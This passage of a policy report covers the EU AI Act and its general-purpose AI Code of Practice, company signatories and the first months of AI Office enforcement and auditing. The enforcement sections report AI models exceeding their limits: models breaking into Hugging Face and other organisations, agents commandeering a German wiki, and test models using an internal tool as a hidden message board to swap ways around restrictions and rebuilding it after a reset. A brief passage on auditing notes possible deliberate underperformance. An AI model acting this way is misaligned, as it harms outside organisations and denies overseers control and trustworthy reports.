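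If that means six percentage points of a company's computing, it is as large as the entire share Anthropic reported for safety research. Auditors could confirm that a company had cut research on more capable models from 66% of its computing to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, but they could not tell whether a code had raised safety research from 6% to 9%.

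## What the EU code requires and what law stands behind it

Under the EU code, a regulator can demand some of the information companies have not volunteered. The AI Act sets the duties behind the code, and they apply to every provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT).

### The duties in the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they built their models, give other companies the information needed to build products on them, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

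Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

The experts who drafted the safety part of the code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, estimate that about 33 models were above the threshold when the code came out. The gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks because one company can have several such models. But the drafters also cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to limit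 the duties to the most advanced ones.

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk a provider may accept. Article 56 therefore has the AI Office arrange codes of practice to supply these details, at least until Europe's standards bodies write a formal standard, which can take years.

### What a signature gives a company

Sources disagree about the code's legal effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) states that following it "provides a presumption of conformity". If that were right, the AI Office would have to treat a company following the code as compliant unless the Office could show otherwise.

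Article 55(2) of the AI Act, which myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* reproduces, lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but it grants a presumption of compliance only to companies that meet a European harmonised standard. No such standard appears to exist yet for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) likewise states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office can therefore find that a signatory has not met its legal duty even if the company has followed every measure in the code.

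The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and to give them "increased trust". It can also take a company's commitments into account when setting a fine. If a company had not carried out every measure immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it catch up.

A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and each company can then decide whether to sign the new version. So a company that dislikes a stricter code can leave, as Twitter left the EU's disinformation code.

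### How a company that refuses must show compliance

A provider that does not sign the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code and explains the differences. It also warns that companies that do not sign may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

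This gives some support to Meta's complaint that the code stretches the law, since a company that rejects the code may still have to refer to it when explaining its own approach. But a gap analysis is only one example of an acceptable explanation. A company with a different and equally good method can defend that method on its merits, which it could not do if the code were law.

The AI Act's original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union" (Springlex, 2024). Nobody had settled what that meant, but on one reading it would have made the code the only way to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, replacing that paragraph with one that has the Commission assess and monitor codes but no longer mentions general validity. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending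 the AI Act* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can still write common rules itself if it finds a code inadequate.

### Who wrote the code, and what they cut

The AI Office began recruiting participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that September. The office appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to write the text, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They published drafts in November, December and March, and took four rounds of comments. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports that the Commission confirmed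 on 1 August that the code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, one day before those articles began to apply.

The participants did not vote on the text, so the experts could include measures that most participants opposed. The experts also removed some measures. The second draft contained key performance indicators, which would have let the AI Office measure how well a company was keeping each commitment. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The number of safety commitments then fell from 16 in March to ten in July, but the remaining ten still cover subjects such as external evaluation and public transparency.

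Whistleblower protection was weakened more during drafting. Soder and Prović point out that earlier drafts included provisions on it, but the final text relies on an existing EU directive that probably does not cover employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The final text mentions not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The experts who wrote the code evidently saw the gap, because on the day it was published they asked the AI Office to open its own whistleblower channel.

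It is hard to tell how much of this was due to lobbying. Model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while most other participants met them in four large plenary sessions where few people could speak. There is a fair argument for separate workshops, since only developers can sign the code and they know the technology best, but the workshops also let developers press for changes without their critics in the room. Leading members of the European Parliament complained of intense lobbying but judged that the core protections had survived. The drafters had to sign a confidentiality declaration that lasts until July 2030, so they can't freely describe who asked for which cut.

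### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. An earlier Commission list had 28. The current list omits eight of those, none of them a major developer, and adds one. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer has signed.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. The AI Act expressly allows the reverse choice, in which a provider of less capable models skips the safety chapter. The Commission has accepted xAI's version anyway. It is an unexpected choice for a company that earned an F in the 2026 AI Safety Index.

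Signatories also belong to a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to help companies apply the code consistently. Agreeing on what vague terms mean would help companies and make breaches easier to identify. But companies could use the Taskforce to settle on the least demanding interpretation, so much will depend on whether the AI Office is willing to overrule them.

### The chapters on transparency and copyright

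Two of the code's three chapters apply to general-purpose models of any size. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes their measures. Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form about each model, keeps every version for ten years, and responds within 14 days when companies that build on the model request the information. The AI Office can also request it. Under the copyright chapter, signatories adopt a copyright policy, respect websites' technical signals against data collection, avoid listed piracy sites, take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and give rightsholders a contact for complaints. Following the copyright chapter helps a company under the AI Act, but a court could still find that it had infringed copyright.

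### One model's path through the ten safety commitments

The safety and security chapter is much longer than the other two. Its ten commitments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, follow roughly the order in which a company would meet them. Suppose a signatory plans to release a new flagship model in the EU on 1 October.

Under Commitment 1, the company must have approved a safety framework by 17 September, two weeks before the release. The framework must describe when the company will run quick tests during development, which risk tiers it uses, what safeguards each tier requires, and when it expects its models to reach the next tier. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The company must review the framework at least once a year and log every change with the reason for it. Stelling and colleagues found this missing from the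 frameworks they scored.

Commitment 2 is to identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- people losing control of the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

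Commitment 3 covers the analysis. For cyberattacks, the company would study past incidents, test the model, work out how an attacker might use it, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". For example, testers might have the model attack 50 simulated company networks and find that it breaks into 21 of them (42%) without help.

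Under Commitment 4, the company uses that result to decide whether the model's risk is acceptable. Suppose its framework puts the next tier of cyber risk at 50%. The code requires a safety margin, because testers may not have seen the model at its best and safeguards may fail. With a margin of ten percentage points, the company has to treat the result of 42% as 52%. The model has then reached the tier, and the company may not release it until the risk has been made acceptable. With a margin of five points, the same model stays below the tier. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not give a size.

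The company takes the cautious view and adds safeguards, which Commitment 5 requires to withstand attempts to get around them. It might, for example, refuse to help with hacking and restrict the strongest cyber abilities to customers it has vetted. Under Commitment 6 it must also protect the model's weights, at a minimum from insiders and outside criminals. The code describes the criminals as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Insiders include the model itself, in case it tries to copy its own weights out. A model less capable than one anyone can download is exempt from this commitment, because a thief would gain little from it.

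After another round of assessment, the company decides that the risks are acceptable. Commitment 7 requires it to send the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. In the report, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It must also include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report by release and the full one up to 15 business days later, which here means by about 22 October. The company must update the report when circumstances change and, for its most capable models, normally every six months.

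The company does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model, so the AI Office might not read the full case for its safety until three weeks after the public began using it. This differs greatly from a licensing system, in which the regulator would have to approve the model before release.

Commitment 8 is about the company rather than the model. The company must make particular people responsible for managing the risks, give them adequate resources, and maintain a workplace where staff can challenge decisions.

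Commitment 9 requires the company to report harm involving its model to the AI Office. If the company learns in December that criminals have used the model to break into a bank, it has five days to send a first report. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

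| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The commitment covers a model's whole life, including development, so it would seem to cover a break-in by models being tested, like the one at Hugging Face. That break-in did not meet the threshold for a report under California's SB 53.

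Commitment 10 requires the company to keep records, in most cases for at least ten years. The company must also publish summaries of its framework and Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove commercial secrets. The AI Office will therefore learn much more than the public. Researchers who want to score companies as Wang and colleagues did will still depend largely on what each company decides to release.

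### How much work the code demands

A company could complete all of these steps with only a few old tests and a small team. The measures on outside evaluators and resources are meant to prevent this, so they matter most to whether the code makes companies do more than they would anyway.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified outside evaluators test it for systemic risks. The outside evaluators must be financially independent of the company and meet other conditions. The code allows two exceptions to the outside testing requirement.

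A company can skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from trivial differences, and the company must not foresee any new kind of danger. The earlier model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the code came out. The exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing product, but it should seldom cover a new flagship, which is usually meant to do more than the last one.

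The other exception is for a company that searches for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The company has to start searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether to release. This exception is easier to abuse because the company judges who is qualified. But the company must justify using the exception in the Model Report, and the AI Office could ask why its competitors were able to find evaluators.

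Under the code, evaluators should have enough computing power and engineering help, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Their efforts to draw out dangerous abilities must match those of the criminals in the company's scenarios. For most risks and methods, the code treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate. A company can test for several risks at once, so this need not delay a release by more than a month, but a company would have difficulty defending a test that lasted only a weekend.

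Measure 8.2 is the closest the code comes to a rule on safety budgets. It requires management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risk, in amounts "appropriate" to the risks, but sets no minimum sum or share. Under the glossary, "appropriate" depends on what is suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing the risks, so a budget too small for the required tests would breach the measure even if it exceeded a rival's.

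This measure would not have protected OpenAI's Superalignment team, because it covers people who assess and manage the risks of particular models, and the team was doing long-term research on controlling future ones. The code's preamble encourages companies to advance the science of safety, but none of the ten commitments specifies how much research they must do. The code is more likely to increase spending on testing, security and risk management, and any new research will probably come from companies that need better tests than they have.

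A separate measure could make budgets easier to check. It requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk management and show them to the AI Office on request. The code does not specify whether a manager's refusal to give evaluators more computing power counts as a key decision. If it does, the AI Office could obtain the kind of information that exposed OpenAI's broken pledge.

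The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, considers how companies should interpret Commitment 8. It combines legal analysis with a comparison to good practice in other safety-critical industries. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which covers who is responsible for what, because it considers this the measure companies most needed clarified. It gives them a detailed checklist for that measure, but for resources it offers only priorities. More than a year after the code came out, companies therefore have much better guidance on assigning responsibilities than on how many people or computers to provide.

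Measure 8.1 describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be good enough. In it, a board committee oversees risk, the executives who build the products are responsible for the risks they create, a separate executive with no product responsibilities monitors them, and an internal auditor reports to the board. Stelling and colleagues found little of this in most companies' frameworks, so if signatories adopt it, that will be one of the clearer cases of a code changing what companies do.

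### Where the company still sets its own limit

Soder and Prović consider the EU code a more exact version of principles that companies and governments had already accepted in Seoul and in the G7's Hiroshima code. The EU code differs from the Seoul commitments mostly in who sees the work and when.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Approve it at least two weeks before release; full copy to the AI Office |
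| Risks to cover | Severe risks, which the company chooses | Four named risks, plus any others the company identifies |
| Danger thresholds | The company sets them | The company sets them, but they must be measurable and include a tier the model has not reached |
| Outside testing | As appropriate | Required, with two exceptions |
| Serious incidents | No deadline | First report within 2 to 15 days |

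The row on thresholds shows the least change. Two companies with identical models could both follow the procedure in Commitment 4 correctly and still set the same tier at 30% and 80% on the same test. If the models scored 42%, the first company would have to add safeguards, while the second could release its model as it was. The code also does not expressly forbid a company from judging its risks by comparison with its rivals' models, an approach OpenAI's framework takes in some circumstances.

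There are reasonable arguments for letting companies set the threshold. Nobody knows what score on a cyber test indicates unacceptable danger, and a fixed number would soon have been out of date. Companies also release their models in different ways. A level of ability that is acceptable in a model offered through a monitored service may be too dangerous in one that anyone can download and modify.

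A weak threshold is also harder to defend under the code than under the Seoul commitments. A signatory has to explain to the AI Office why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. Its framework must also be at least "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond what providers generally accept as best practice, so a company can't justify a low standard by pointing to competitors with the same one.

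Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office can accept that a company followed the procedure and still find that it failed to reduce a systemic risk under Article 55. If following the code were enough to establish compliance, a company with a lenient threshold could argue that it had completed every step and that the AI Office had no case. The lack of a presumption also gives companies less certainty, which was one of Meta's objections. Whether the AI Office will overrule a large developer's judgement depends more on its staff and its willingness to act than on the text.

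### Does the code cover AI agents?

The AI Act became law before companies began selling many AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over a series of steps with little human supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits agents poorly. They say it assumes that a product's risks are fairly stable once it is on sale, and that lawmakers can divide responsibility neatly among the company that makes the model, the company that builds a product on it, and the customer who uses it. An agent's risks depend heavily on its tools, instructions and surroundings. The model's developer cannot anticipate all of these, and the company that adds the tools may not know the model's weaknesses.

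The code has the same starting point, since its safety chapter applies to providers of models and not to those who build systems from them. But its drafters clearly had agents in mind. They list as sources of risk a model's ability to act autonomously, use tools and evade human oversight, and its tendency to collude with other AI systems. Companies must test a model with the kind of tools and supporting software they expect it to be used with. They may also have to update its Model Report if they give it new tools after release. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge much of this and credit the code with extensive measures against misuse. Their criticism applies more strongly to the Act's rules for finished AI systems.

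The code works best when one company develops the model and runs the agent, because that company can see what the agent does and must include its own use of the model in its risk assessment. The code is less effective when someone else builds the agent. The developer must account for such products in its tests only if it knows about them, and a small firm that connects a model to a company's payment system may never tell the developer. The measures for agents that interact with one another are even weaker. The code mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents among them, but only as examples of safeguards a company might choose. If agents from three developers together caused harm that none would have caused alone, each developer's Model Report could have been accurate, and all three developers might not have warned the AI Office.

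## What the first months of EU enforcement show

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, a year after those rules took effect. It has since sent formal questions to dozens of developers and pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke into other organisations' systems. As of early December, the European Commission had not announced a model evaluation, a corrective order or a fine.

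### The powers in sequence

The AI Act gives the AI Office four main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

| Article | What the AI Office can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | At any time, if it states its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to the model and if necessary its source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
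| 93 | Request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary; an order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the provider breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence |

The AI Office does not always have to take these steps in order. For example, Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is punishable on its own. The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of a larger turnover exceeds €15 million.

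The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests a measure under Article 93. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during these talks, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The White House cannot make a company's promises under the 2026 accord binding without a new law.

Only eight member states had set up a contact point for supervising AI by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. National governments can't hold up the Act's rules for general-purpose models, however, because the AI Office has "sole authority" over those models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes.

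Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This covers models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none of the models that OpenAI and Google now sell as their best. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) advises providers to work out which of their models the AI Office can already act on and to document their reasoning.

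### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date fits a statement on 26 August by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) gives the later date of 1 September, when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

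Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

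The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered its informal questions. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission sends a second, and it can fine the company for ignoring that one too.

The safety questions cover mostly the same topics as the EU code, so a signatory could answer many of them from its safety framework and Model Reports. Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the code by now or to have met the aims of its three chapters another way.

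The Commission had warned that companies that refused the code might receive more questions. It is hard to tell whether they did, because Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. This suggests that cooperation mattered at least as much as signing. A company that refused to sign could presumably have avoided a request in the first round by talking regularly to the AI Office.

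Signing the code did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny. In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the break-in at Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

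In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission has not published the answers, which could be valuable even if no fine follows, because nobody outside the companies had a reliable count of incidents.

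### Channels for complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office also needs information that companies would rather not share. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three ways for other people to supply it.

Any person or company can file a complaint through a general tool, but only about finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can use a separate channel to allege that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that neither route is anonymous, because the Commission checks whether the complainant has the right to complain. The lack of anonymity could deter a small firm that depends on the developer it wants to report.

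The third channel is a whistleblower tool that lets people who work with a provider report it and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office opened it in November 2025, four months after the experts who drafted the code had asked for one. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes that confidentiality was at first the main safeguard for users. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, though it probably does little to protect an engineer in San Francisco. The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the three channels.

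### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of incident reporting

The July break-in is the best available test of whether the EU's reporting duty works. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). For a breach like this one, the EU code gives a company five days to report after it learns that its model was involved.

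Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July without knowing whose models had carried it out, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", Yicai reported. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

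A Commission official gave a different account on 31 July, telling reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Benifei may have been right about how members of parliament found out, but the Commission seems to have known earlier.

The Commission has not said when OpenAI contacted it. If OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only after Hugging Face's disclosure, and told the AI Office before making its announcement on 21 July, it met the five-day deadline. The speed of that report is little evidence that the reporting duty works, however, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police and OpenAI was unlikely to be able to keep its role quiet.

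### Whether the law covered the incident

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. He considers this a structural gap, since companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release.

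There are two main replies. First, DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in Europe. Second, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An attack on another company's servers certainly affects the real world, but MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear whether an escape counts as real-world testing. Bastians and Herbosch, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), think the Hugging Face incident was reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

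The argument based on Sol seems the stronger of the two, but it depends on the facts of this case. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. If that model had acted alone, the argument for a legal duty to report would have been much weaker.

The EU code avoids this problem because signatories must also report incidents during development, which may be more than the Act requires. If Küsters is right, the code entitled the AI Office to information that the Act did not, but the Commission could not fine a company for withholding it, since it can only punish breaches of the Act. A company that had refused to sign the code would not have had to report these incidents. Küsters suggests closing the gap through the code or official guidance. Changing the Act would bind every provider but take longer.

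### Incidents that OpenAI did not report, or reported late

OpenAI's handling of two less serious incidents is more worrying. In the spring, its agents took over a disused German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to one another over two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when. OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

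Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contradicts this, listing the wiki among the incidents OpenAI had not reported. Both accounts appear to be based on Commission statements from early September, when spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned companies that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". OpenAI may have filed its report between the two statements, but only the Commission or the company could confirm that.

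There is less doubt about the other incident. In September, independent security researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report.

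OpenAI may have had no duty to report either incident. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything from the wiki or did measurable damage, and the code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm. The Next Web notes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without a concrete consequence.

That is a serious weakness, because harmless misbehaviour can be the best warning of an attack. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff said test models had been using an internal software tool as a shared message board to exchange ways around their restrictions. OpenAI reset the board and closed the flaws, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. According to Küsters, the renewed exchange eventually led to the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report the first message board, the AI Office could have asked how the company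 would stop it from coming back.

A reporting duty also depends on the company noticing the incident. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and outside researchers found the other two cases. The chance of detection, which helps determine whether a penalty is effective, has so far depended heavily on outsiders. Companies may also hesitate to report borderline cases if a report brings more questions. According to act legal, the Commission has tried to reassure them that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

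### The dispute over pace and staffing

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people in September. Pour Demain, a policy group, judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

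If a thorough evaluation of one model took 20 specialists three months, the unit's 36 people could complete about seven a year, and only if they did nothing else. Researchers estimated that 33 models were already above the Act's threshold for systemic risk in mid-2025. But the AI Office doesn't have to evaluate every model, because it can start with the companies' own reports and hire independent experts for cases that raise concerns. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts also advises the Office and can alert it to a dangerous model. The Office has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser.

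Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Voss is an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, so his criticism was more than routine opposition. Two other members of the European Parliament and Stuart Russell signed the November open letter that called for full enforcement of the Act and the code. The letter also asked the EU to support the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed.

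The letter was addressed to the heads of government in the European Council, and the Commission does not appear to have answered it publicly. Its replies to similar criticism have been general. According to Bot Mutiny, Virkkunen said in Dublin that "we stand ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. She has not explained what would lead the AI Office to move from questions to an evaluation.

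Four months without a fine is normal for the Commission. It opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The AI Office sent its first requests only three weeks after it gained the power to do so, during the Brussels summer break. The critics' better argument is that the technology moves faster than the Commission. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a two-year investigation into the models behind the July break-in would end long after the company had replaced them. An early evaluation of a current model would therefore be a better sign of serious enforcement than a large fine for an old one.

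### Has companies' conduct changed?

In May, before the AI Office could compel it to cooperate, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by then but had not discussed access to its models, according to *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026). Both companies had signed the code, so signing alone doesn't explain the difference. The approaching deadline may have encouraged OpenAI, though companies also have commercial reasons to be on good terms with regulators.

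Two days before the powers took effect, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such an account helps the AI Office compare a company's promises with its conduct, but it is poor evidence that the code changed what the company does. According to Yicai, the practices OpenAI cited in a blog post that summer include system cards (its reports on new models), a network of outside red-teamers and a published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI had introduced all three by May 2024, more than a year before the EU published the code.

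The largest changes, OpenAI's two-week pause and its costly new monitoring, came after the break-in. No EU order required them, and the company had plenty of reason to make them without one.

OpenAI's new internal framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models faster is a more plausible effect of EU pressure. The company announced it on 16 September, when it also disclosed further cases of misbehaviour. The Commission had warned companies about their incident reports earlier that month. But OpenAI had already promised the framework on 5 September, when it confirmed what outside researchers had found on the German wiki, so embarrassment may have mattered as much as the law.

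These causes will be hard to separate for any leading developer, because the AI Office gained its powers only 12 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. Companies were also under pressure from customers, American officials and their own staff at the time. The Commission keeps companies' answers to its questions confidential, so a company could have improved its security considerably in response to a request without anyone outside noticing.

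The requests on copyright may provide a cleaner test of whether the threat of a penalty changes what companies do. The summer's break-ins gave companies no new reason to describe their training data, and anyone can check whether a company has published the summary that the Act requires. If most of the 30 or more companies publish one within a few months of receiving a request, the threat of a penalty will probably be much of the reason. Nobody appears to have published a count yet. The summary costs little to produce, so even a high count would not show that a developer would delay a profitable model because the AI Office asked it to.

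## How compliance is checked and audited

After four months of enforcement, the AI Office still relies mostly on what companies tell it and what outsiders happen to discover. People who check compliance with the purely voluntary codes usually have even less information. Their access ranges from a company's announcements to its internal records and staff, and it limits what they can establish.

| Kind of check | What the checker sees | A false claim it could catch | A false claim it would miss |
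|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-report | What the company writes | "We have had no serious incidents", if a victim has gone public | The same claim, if no outsider knows of an incident |
| Scorecard | Everything the company has published | "We have published a full safety framework" | "We follow our framework" |
| Test on a released model | The product's behaviour | "Our model refuses to help with cyberattacks" | "We tested the model before releasing it" |
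| Test before release | Unreleased versions, sometimes without safeguards | "Even without safeguards, the model is too weak to be dangerous" | "We have no stronger model in internal use" |
| Audit with internal access | Records, systems and staff | "Our safety team approved this release" | "We have shown you everything", if the company hides things well |

A self-report is most useful when it is specific. California's attorney general, for example, is using OpenAI's public assurances about secure testing against the company in court. Scorecards such as the AI Safety Index make it easier to notice when a company has a less detailed framework than its rivals or has deleted a promise, but a company with excellent documents could score well even if its staff are careless.

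Anyone with an account can test a released model, so this check is inexpensive and hard for a company to prevent. But the results come after the public has started using the model, and the company may change it the following week. Testing before release leaves time to fix problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the British and American government institutes have found problems that developers then fixed before release.

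Even a good pre-release test relies partly on trusting the company. When the research group METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had to consider whether the model was deliberately performing below its ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning made this seem unlikely, and that OpenAI's self-reported answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence in the results.

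### What a full audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets out a detailed plan for checks with internal access. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024 and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Several of his co-authors work for groups that could carry them out, so they have a stake in the idea.

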